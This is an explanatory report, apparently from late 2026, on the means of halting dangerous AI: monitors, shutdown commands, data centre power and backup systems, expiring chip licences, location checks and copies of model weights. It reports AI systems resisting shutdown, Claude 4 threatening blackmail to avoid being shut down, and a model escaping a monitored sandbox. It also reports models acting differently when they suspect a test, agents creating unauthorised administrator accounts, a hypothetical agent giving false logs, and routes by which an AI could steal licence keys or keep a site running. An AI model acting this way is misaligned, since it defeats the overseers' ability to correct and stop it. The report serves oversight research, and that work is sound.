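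AISI also had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

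Another difficulty is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This makes its good behaviour in such tests weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

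The 96% figure does not mean that the model believed it was in a test every time, or that it behaved well only for that reason, let alone that it has hidden aims. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure. Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had influenced one of its choices, and found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this makes the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

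A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well to pass, or it may do harm because it thinks nothing is real. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model claims to be in a simulation.

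### Ignoring a command to shut down

Once people notice a problem, the easiest response is to tell the system to stop. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models would comply. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

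Clear instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown came before its current task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%, while telling it to put shutdown above everything else lowered the rate to 2%.

Thorstad does not think these results show that future systems would resist shutdown to carry out a catastrophe. The test involved a single harmless task, and much of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from one model. The models also had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown was important. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting completely when the instructions explained either how to shut down or why.

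This makes confusion about the instructions a better explanation than a desire to survive. But that is not entirely reassuring, since someone in an emergency may not have time to find the wording that works. Thorstad also mentions an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. That is harder to explain by unclear instructions, although the situation was also artificial.

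These models all date from 2025, and their rates do not apply to the models of late 2026. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident offer some newer evidence about whether a model obeys an instruction to stay within its task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of its limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Newer models may therefore be more restrained, but these experiments did not test whether the models accept being shut down.

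Resistance to a software shutdown is a reason to want a physical switch. A shutdown command works only if the software that receives it carries it out, and a capable agent may be able to interfere with that software. During the OpenAI incident, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Cutting the power doesn't require the model's cooperation, so it works equally well whether the model is resisting or has misunderstood. This advantage depends on keeping the switch out of the system's reach, because staff who can cut the power only through a networked control panel are still relying on software.

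## Shutting down a single data centre

Engineers design data centres to keep running through almost any fault in their power supply, so anyone who wants to shut one down has to overcome the equipment that keeps it running. The California Energy Commission's *Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2022) describes CA3, a data centre that the company Vantage proposed for Santa Clara with a reliability target of 99.999%, which allows about five minutes without power a year.

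### The parts of the building

Electricity reaches a large site along high-voltage lines and passes through a substation, which lowers the voltage. Some sites have a spare line. Another proposal before the California Energy Commission includes the site's own substation and two independent lines from the electricity company. The company would have to disconnect both lines to cut the site off.

A data centre's uninterruptible power supply is a set of batteries that takes over the moment the grid voltage falters. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains how these systems work in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The batteries carry a site only through a brief disturbance, or until its generators start. Some operators install large battery units of 2 to 5 MW, while others put a small one of 3 to 4 kW in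 each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. A 100 MW site would need 20 to 50 of the large units or at least 25,000 of the small ones. Nobody could quickly switch off 25,000 batteries by hand, but they soon run down if nothing recharges them.

Almost all large data centres also have backup generators, often diesel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026). CA3's design has 44 diesel generators of 2.75 MW each. Together they could produce 121 MW, which is more than the building's maximum demand of 96 MW. The California Energy Commission notes that four of them support cooling equipment and general building services, so a grid failure would not stop the cooling either.

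CA3 would have four floors with four computer suites on each. Every suite would have its own electrical room, so staff could cut the power to one of the sixteen suites and leave the other customers' computers running.

Operators supervise all this equipment through control software and protect it with guards, fences and locked doors. The times in the table are rough estimates, measured from the moment somebody with access acts.

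| What people switch off | Who can do it | How long it takes | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen servers, through software | Operator, or the customer using them | Seconds to minutes | All other servers |
| Power to one room | Operator's technicians | Minutes | The other rooms |
| Network links | Operator, telecoms companies | Minutes | The machines, without outside contact |
| Cooling | Operator's technicians | Minutes, until the chips overheat | Batteries, generators and network equipment, for a while |
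| Grid supply | Electricity company, or the operator at its own substation | Minutes | Everything, on batteries and generators |
| Generators and batteries | Operator's technicians | Minutes to hours | Everything, on grid power |

As the last two rows show, a building has no single power source to cut, so shutting it down immediately requires both cutting the grid supply and disabling the backup equipment.

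### Six rungs, and an agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in order of escalation. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
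| 2. Disconnect it from networks or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Model-level shutdown | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Facility-level shutdown | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
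| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Telecoms companies, internet exchanges, data centre operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines outside the United States |

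Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space and power from the operator. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins to extract money from them.

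The first rung fails because the agent gives the firm false logs, the second because nobody has a complete list of the agent's accounts, and the third because the developer has nothing to switch off. The data centre operator, however, should know which machines the firm leases, and it can cut their power without access to the agent's software or help from the developer. It only needs a convincing reason to act against a paying customer.

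If the operator will not shut down a data centre, cutting its grid power is a poor substitute. An operator that refuses can keep the machines running on backup generators, and if the operator is merely unreachable, the generators start automatically. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) describes the main difficulty as legal, but the backup equipment would remain a problem even if the law posed no obstacle.

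### What happened when the grid faltered

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and two accidents there tested their backup power on a large scale.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. NERC found that data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power in response. Many had controls that count voltage dips and typically move the building to backup power after three in a minute. The building then stays on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand, so about 1,260 MW remained off the grid for hours. In *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 data centre connections that dropped off, each carrying between 2 and 85 MW.

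*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes a second, larger accident, which began when a cable came loose on a transmission line at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026. The first data centres to switch to backup power removed 2,970 MW of demand from the grid, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. This raised the grid's voltage, which made more data centres switch. Within two minutes about 3,800 MW had moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

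A similar event in February 2025 involved 1.8 gigawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. Grid operators consider these events dangerous, but Power Magazine points out that the switch to backup power is a success for the data centre.

The two accidents show that backup equipment at dozens of sites takes over without a human decision. It would probably do the same if an electricity company deliberately cut off a building running a rogue AI. The accidents don't show how long the data centres could have run without the grid, because it could still have supplied them when they disconnected.

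The accidents also suggest that disconnecting one site would not endanger the wider grid. PJM reported that a loss of demand in July 2026 did not affect its grid's reliability. That loss was more than three times the power that the computing hardware at New Carlisle, the largest AI site, can use.

### How long the fuel lasts

After a grid cut, a site with diesel generators can run until its tanks are empty. The Californian proposal with two power lines has forty generators and enough fuel for 72 hours at full design load, according to the California Energy Commission. CA3 would use a similar number of generators for its 96 MW, so 72 hours is a reasonable assumption for a site of 100 MW. In that time the site would use

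100 MW × 72 hours = 7,200 megawatt-hours.

A large diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so the tanks would need to hold about 1.8 million litres, or fifty to sixty road tanker loads, to last three days. After that, the site would need another tanker roughly every hour, and police could stop those at the gate.

The site could last much longer if it did less. Fuel use falls roughly in line with demand, so

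running time ≈ 72 hours × (design load ÷ actual load).

At half load, the fuel would last about six days. If the site turned off everything except 10 MW of equipment, the fuel would last a month. A single copy of a model needs far less power than that. An operator who wanted to protect a copy, or an AI system that had taken over the building's controls, could keep one running until the generators needed repair.

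This delay can make a shutdown too late. In the invented example, a 21-hour shutdown was fast enough to stop an AI system that needed three days to establish itself elsewhere. If the staff could cut only the grid supply, and the site then ran on diesel for 72 hours, the shutdown would take 93 hours, which is too long.

Cutting the grid connection might never stop a data centre that has its own gas plant, because a pipeline can supply the turbines indefinitely. xAI, for example, built a power plant with as many as 35 gas turbines for its Colossus data centre in Memphis, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Closing the pipeline could stop the turbines within minutes, because such a site has no large store of gas. Responders would also have to shut off any grid connection or diesel generators.

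Some sites use gas for their backup generators. The California Energy Commission reviewed one such site in San Jose, with up to 100 MW of gas backup generation. The 72-hour limit would not apply there either, and the gas supplier would also have to cooperate.

On-site power is not always reliable. Malik, in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, reports that sudden swings in demand are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems at AI sites. Training causes especially heavy wear because hundreds of thousands of chips can speed up or slow down together. Turbines at Colossus developed cracks, according to one of Malik's sources, and parts have broken off small gas engines elsewhere. Backup power at an AI site may therefore fail sooner than the Virginia accidents suggest, but responders can't rely on it failing.

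### Removing every source of power

To stop a whole building quickly, people have to cut the grid supply, disable the generators and drain or disconnect the batteries. BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), a French official investigation, shows how long this took during a fire at a data centre in Strasbourg. The site belonged to the cloud company OVH, and the fire broke out on the night of 10 March 2021:

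- **00:35:** A fire alarm went off.
- **00:59:** Firefighters arrived and asked the electricity company to cut the power.
- **01:13:** OVH's staff cut the backup power in the burning building.
- **01:28:** They did the same in the three neighbouring buildings.
- **01:50:** The electricity company cut the grid supply remotely.
- **02:14:** The burning building still had current.
- **03:28:** No current remained anywhere on the site.

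The firefighters had waited two and a half hours, partly because of who owned the substation feeding the building. The electricity company said its technicians could not work there because it belonged to OVH. By the time the technicians reached the site, the fire had made working there too dangerous anyway, so they had to cut the supply from further away.

The site's design made it harder to cut the power. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* reports that the fire service found no electrical cut-off mechanism in the building. Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters* explains that OVH also had to disable the generators before the grid supply went off, or they would have started automatically.

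A shutdown without a fire should be faster, because nobody would have to work around flames and electric arcs more than a metre long. But everyone involved in Strasbourg wanted the power off, and nothing was trying to keep it on. The fire also shows how much can depend on one site. At worst, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable, although that was partly because the fire destroyed equipment.

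On 1 March 2026, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power and the generators, according to an Amazon statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. About five hours after the impact, Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

An outside authority can therefore both stop a data centre and decide when it restarts. The second power matters when an operator is eager to resume business before anyone understands what went wrong. However, Amazon had good reason to let the firefighters in. A harder test of outside authority would be a case in which the operator objected or did not believe there was an emergency.

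### Getting through the door

Guards and locked doors make a hand-operated switch more reliable, because they keep out anyone who might restart the machines or tamper with the equipment. But they can also delay the people who need to use the switch.

During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, someone at Facebook (now Meta) issued a command to check the capacity of the network that joins the company's data centres. The command accidentally disconnected all of them, because a tool that should have blocked it had a bug (Facebook, 2021). As a result, the rest of the internet could not find Facebook's servers, although the servers that tell other computers where to find them were still working.

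Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres remotely during the outage, because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of the tools they used to investigate outages had failed too. The company sent people to the sites, but it took extra time to get them in and give them secure access to the machines. The equipment was hard to modify even in person, because Facebook had chosen hardware that resists tampering. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

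Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees also could not enter their offices because their digital badges had stopped working, and Popular Science says the card key system failed. Facebook's own account attributes the delay at the data centres to security measures that were working as intended, not to broken badge readers.

Facebook argued that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That trade-off is reasonable for a social network, where a few more hours offline mainly lose the company money and inconvenience users, but less reasonable for a site that might have to stop a dangerous AI system, because the system could copy itself elsewhere during those hours.

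Emergency access should be arranged in advance, with mechanical keys and a way for guards to identify responders when the network is down. This is better than weakening the doors, which would also let intruders in. Responders who plan to disconnect the network should get people inside first, or they may lock themselves out, as Facebook did by accident.

Facebook had prepared for large failures by deliberately taking whole data centres or regions offline. It credited these drills with helping it restart safely, because a sudden return of traffic and power demand could have caused new crashes. Such drills could also make a shutdown easier to order, since an operator who knows how to restart a site has less to fear from stopping it. But Facebook had never rehearsed losing its entire network, as it did in this outage.

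### Hand switches, software and the conditions for success

Software can act much faster than people who have to drive to a building. It can also stop selected machines and leave the rest running. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios.

A capable AI system might interfere with a software switch, and a simple mistake can break the network that the switch relies on, as happened at Facebook. A technician who opens a circuit breaker by hand avoids both problems. This is slower and may require cutting power to a whole room, but if the technician locks the breaker open, hacked software cannot close it again. The lock is important because much of a data centre's equipment restores power automatically.

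A site should have both a software shutdown and a hand switch. Software can stop most faulty systems within seconds, and the hand switch remains available if the software has failed or someone has tampered with it.

Staff need to know where the hand switch is and what else they must turn off. BEA-RI recommended that OVH write and rehearse emergency procedures for making its electrical equipment safe. For an AI site, rehearsals should include a night with few staff and a day when the network is down. Outsiders also need to know whom to call. Wharton describes draft NERC rules that would register the owner and operator of any computing site of at least 50 MW that has a high-voltage connection. The rules are meant to keep the grid stable, but the register could also help responders reach the right company.

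A facility-level shutdown has a good chance of stopping a dangerous system within minutes of the decision if all of these conditions hold:

- The system runs only at that site, and the operator knows which machines it uses.
- The operator is willing to stop them, or responders can enter and do it themselves.
- Trained staff are on site and can cut the grid, generators and batteries without using the network.
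- Other customers and essential services can cope with losing the machines that go down.

The agent on leased machines could meet most of these conditions. The data centre's operator can look up the firm's racks in a contract and cut their power without cutting power to the whole building. But the hospitals the agent has broken into might first have to convince the operator that the firm is the source of the attack, while the firm's own logs show nothing wrong.

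## Off switches built into chips

An operator who refuses to shut down a data centre can keep it running on generators for days. A control inside the chips could stop it without anyone entering the building or cutting its power. Under the main proposal, each chip needs a valid licence and stops or slows down when the licence runs out, so people could stop a machine by not renewing its licence.

### How an expiring licence works

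A chip licence is a short digital message that permits one chip to do a fixed amount of work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a scheme in which a regulator issues the licences, though a chip's maker could issue them in the same way:

1. The regulator writes a licence stating how much work the chip may do, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has.
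2. The chip's owner loads the licence into the chip's memory, ideally with some spares.
3. When the chip starts up, it confirms that nobody has altered its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key that matches the regulator's private key. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so the owner can't forge a licence.
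5. The chip counts its clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its calculations, and compares the total with its allowance.
6. When it has used up the allowance, it looks for an unused spare and halts if it finds none.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which the licence covers a set number of operations or memory transfers, and an unlicensed chip may keep working at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body use renewals as a "pause button" for AI development.

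Engineers call this offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection. The owner can bring a new licence into the building on a physical device. Without a connection, however, nobody can cancel a licence the chip already holds, so the chip can keep working until that licence runs out. A chip that obeyed a stop command sent over the internet could be shut off sooner, but its owner could block the command by unplugging the network cable.

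### Choosing the length of a licence

A regulator that stops issuing licences has to wait for the existing ones to run out. A stolen chip, or one running a rogue AI, can keep working for up to one full term. Shorter terms reduce this delay but make accidental outages likelier. If the licensing service breaks down, and licences expire at evenly spread times, the share of chips that stop is roughly

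length of the breakdown ÷ length of the licence.

The table applies this to a six-hour breakdown, about as long as Facebook's outage in 2021, assuming the chips run constantly and hold no spare licences.

| Licence length | Longest time a lost chip can run | Share of chips that stop during a six-hour breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | All |
| 1 day | 1 day | 25% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 0.8% |
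| 1 year | 1 year | 0.07% |

Spare licences would prevent many accidental outages, but they would also lengthen the delay before a stolen chip shuts down. A chip with a one-day licence and an unused one-day spare would keep running through the six-hour breakdown, but a thief could run it for up to two days.

In the invented example of a 21-hour shutdown, the staff took 20 hours to decide, and the AI system needed three days to establish itself elsewhere. If the regulator relied on licences instead of a power switch, the licences would have to expire within the remaining 52 hours. Thirty-day licences would usually expire too late.

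A licence that counts work instead of time has another gap, because a chip that is switched off uses none of its allowance. If an AI system controlled 1,000 chips, each licensed for 30 days of work, and needed 50 chips to run a copy of itself, it could use 50 at a time and keep going for 600 days. A fixed expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would then need a clock that its holder could not stop or set back.

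### Proving what a chip is running and where it is

Remote attestation lets a machine prove its identity and state to someone elsewhere. Nvidia offers this in Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring the chips in data centres. Software on the data centre's server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with built-in credentials. Nvidia's server compares them with the values an unaltered chip should produce and returns a pass or a fail. The service repeats this check every day or whenever the customer asks.

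Passing an attestation check shows that a chip is genuine and its firmware is intact, but not which model it is running or what the model is doing, so unaltered chips running a rogue AI would pass. A machine could in principle attest to the rest of its software, including the model it has loaded. A regulator could then refuse to renew a licence unless the chip was running approved software.

Location checks rely on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a signed reply. The signature stops another machine closer to the server from answering in its place. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

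greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip's reply arrives over fibre 10 ms after the query was sent, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. A radio link is faster than fibre and could raise this limit to about 1,500 km. Slow equipment or an indirect route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but its holder can't make it seem closer than the speed of light allows.

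Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If smugglers had taken it to Shenzhen in China, its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 ms through fibre. A reply within 10 ms would rule out Shenzhen. A slow reply would justify an inspection but would not prove smuggling.

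*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of location checks by the American advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the checks can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). A single server could establish this only if a signal's round trip to the chip took less than 0.8 ms, so the server would have to be near the data centre. Location checks can help people find chips, but they don't show which chips are running a dangerous system, and they can't stop a chip.

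### Products, prototypes and proposals

| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remote attestation of firmware and configuration | In products |
| Location checks by signal delay | In use on some chips |
| Expiring licences | Proposal |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposal |

Attestation is the most established of these. Fleet Intelligence supports it on Nvidia's two newest generations of data centre chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A separate service from Intel also covers the older H100.

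Researchers had demonstrated location checks on H100 chips by 2025. That December, Nvidia presented its monitoring software as an optional service that could not change how a chip operates. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the software, called Fleet Intelligence, for overseas "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses communication delays to assess where chips are.

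Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. If each used as much power as an H100, their servers would draw about 130 MW, roughly an eighth of what the computing hardware at New Carlisle can use. Nvidia has not explained how it will enforce the new requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

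In 2024, a group of researchers including James Petrie proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are more ambitious than a simple licence. A small security processor would sit next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and check the chip's work against a set of rules. The rules might, for instance, limit the size of a training run but allow the chip to serve approved models. Governments could agree on new rules later and update the processor without replacing the chip.

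In 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave its lowest readiness rating to both location tracking in hardware and hardware that restricts how people use chips. This rating meant that no working prototype existed. The rating for location tracking is now out of date, but no comparable product has appeared for expiring licences.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is an American bill against chip smuggling. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* explains that the version introduced in 2025 would also have required the Commerce Department to assess further mechanisms, including ones that slow down or disable a chip.

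In June, the Republican congressman Huizenga (2026) put forward a narrower version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require advanced data centre chips that leave the United States to be covered by a security mechanism that shows whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be a location check, a regular audit, or a statement from a trusted company that it still has all of its chips.

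The CAIS Action Fund claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. Huizenga's text is weaker and states only that nothing in the bill directs the department to require one. It also exempts all chips inside the United States, so even if the department did require a kill switch under this law, the requirement would not apply to New Carlisle, Colossus 2 or any other American site.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the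 Trump administration had not endorsed it.

On 3 December, the last senator who had to approve the bill agreed to include it in the final defence package. Eastland adds in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had changed the bill very little. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence package every year for half a century. The United States is therefore likely to require a way of tracking exported chips, but not a way of switching them off.

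### Preparing for a worldwide halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants governments to go much further. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development and use worldwide. They believe that AI is likely to cause human extinction unless governments change course, and they favour an eventual halt. But they argue that even people who disagree should want humanity to be able to stop if it decides to.

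Barnett and Scher's off switch depends heavily on controlling chips, but they do not offer a finished design. In their agenda, they ask which computers governments would have to monitor during a halt, and how governments could confirm that nobody was using known computers to break it. They acknowledge that an off switch would be difficult to build and would delay the benefits of AI.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of the tools for such a halt. The most mature are simple ones, and governments could already use them to track chip shipments, inspect data centres and impose building-level restrictions. Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently would take significant work to develop. Making models run only on particular hardware would make stolen weights much less useful, but this is at the lowest level of readiness.

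One plan in the paper needs no new chip features. Governments would stop the production of new AI chips, and rival states could use satellite images and electricity readings to check that factories had closed. This would limit future systems but would not switch off existing ones.

### Who else could use the switch

Nvidia opposes off switches in chips. In August 2025, its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and warned that they create a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a malicious shutdown could be dangerous. The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

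It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it after a public backlash.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument, though that does not make its technical objection wrong. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) notes that a Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips.

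The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks have little in common with the Clipper Chip, because they need only a software update, don't read anyone's data and can't disable a chip. This is a good defence of location checks, but not of licences, whose purpose is to disable chips. Supporters of licences can say that an openly documented control is not a secret backdoor, and that they would put it only in data centre chips, not in medical scanners. That answers the complaint about secrecy, but licences would still have a single point of failure.

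An attacker who captured the private key could forge licences and keep any chip running. One who only blocked renewals could stop every chip once its current licence and any spares ran out. Long licences would give the regulator days or weeks to repair the service before most chips stopped, while hourly licences would give it less than an hour. Short licences would work best against a rogue AI, but they would also make blocked renewals most harmful.

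An AI system trying to keep itself running would have a strong reason to steal the key. OpenAI's own agents have broken into the company, so a signing key on an ordinary company network looks like a poor safeguard. The regulator could keep the key on an isolated machine, or require signatures from several keys kept in different places.

### Tampering and older chips

Whoever has a chip can spend months trying to defeat its controls, and may have good reason to. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. The 2024 licence design suggests comparing a chip's several internal clocks to detect attempts to distort the count. Opening and altering chips one at a time would be slow and expensive for anyone who wanted 20,000 of them, but might be practical for the few dozen that one copy of a model may need. A firmware flaw would be worse, because an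 attacker could use it on every chip of the same type.

Chips already in use present another difficulty, since they last for years. Some could receive new controls through a firmware update. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes adding location checks this way as a well-defined technical task, and enforcement as the harder problem. Owners can avoid the controls by refusing the update, unless their chips stop working without it.

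If every new chip required a licence, older chips would quickly become a small share of the world's AI compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites a 2025 forecast that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, the older chips' share would fall to a tenth over the same period. Training a frontier model without licensed chips would then be much harder, but a tenth of the world's compute would still be enough to run a great many copies of a finished model.

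### Power over the licences

Whoever signs the licences could decide which companies and countries may use advanced AI. A government could use this power to cut off a rival or silence critics. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian rule among the main risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's researchers accept that such measures would greatly expand international government authority.

Several governments could share the power. If there are n signatories and a licence needs k signatures, then

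k signatories can keep a chip running, and n − k + 1 can stop it.

If all five signatories must approve new licences, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, the chips stop only if all five refuse. If three signatures are required, three governments must agree either to keep the chips running or to shut them down. This protects against abuse by a single government, but it may be slow in an emergency, because three governments have to be convinced to refuse before the current licences run out.

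### Enforcing rules and stopping a rogue AI

Licences are much better suited to enforcing rules on companies and states than to stopping an AI that is trying to keep running. A developer that breaks a rule about training usually needs thousands of chips for weeks. Under 30-day licences, Meta's 54-day training run on 16,384 chips would have needed at least one renewal, and tampering with a few dozen of the chips would not have avoided this. A regulator could also wait for a licence to expire, since a smuggled chip that runs for another month is unlikely to cause a disaster.

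A rogue AI might need far fewer chips and far less time. It could also look for flaws in the firmware, steal a signing key or collect spare licences in advance. Licences would still be valuable because a regulator could refuse renewals for a whole region without knowing which machines the AI was using, and without the cooperation of any data centre operator. Doing so would also stop everyone else's licensed chips in that region.

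Someone would still have to decide to refuse renewals. Nobody could approve licences for millions of chips by hand, so the licensing service would probably renew them automatically until someone stopped it.

Even hourly licences would affect only the chips that need them. A rogue AI could move to older chips, to chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme, or to home computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* favours leaving home computers unmonitored, unless dangerous models have already spread or need very little compute.

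## Copies running on other computers

Closing a data centre or cutting off its chips stops only the copies of a model running there. Because a model is a file, the same weights can run in many places at once. Who can stop a copy depends on what kind of copy it is.

| Kind of copy | Where it runs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Served by the developer | Many data centres, often rented | The developer, through software, or each site's operator |
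| Licensed to a customer | Machines the customer owns or leases | The customer, or the operator of the building |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Anyone's machines | Whoever controls each machine |
| Stolen, or made by the system itself | Machines that the thief or the system chose | The machines' owners, once they know about it |

The copies that a developer serves are the easiest to stop, even if there are thousands, because the developer can stop serving the model everywhere at once. Closing a single building may hardly interrupt a popular model, since software can send users' requests to another site when one fails. The developer cannot shut off a licensed copy in this way, as in the hypothetical case of the agent on leased machines, although a contract at least records who received the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody has a complete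 list of the people who have done so.

A model might also end up on other computers without permission, either because people steal the weights or because an AI system copies itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model normally can't read its own weights, but an agent with access to a computer's files could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance. Whether an agent can do this depends largely on where the weights are. If an agent on a customer's laptop sends every question to a model on the developer's servers, the laptop has no weights to copy. An agent that works inside the developer's own network may be able to reach them much more easily.

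### How large a copy is

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, chips have to hold the weights in their memory. A server with eight chips of 192 GB each has

8 × 192 GB = 1,536 GB,

so the weights fit, and about a third of the memory remains for the text the model is working on.

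The time needed to send the file over a network is

transfer time = size in bytes × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second.

Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, 1 TB takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

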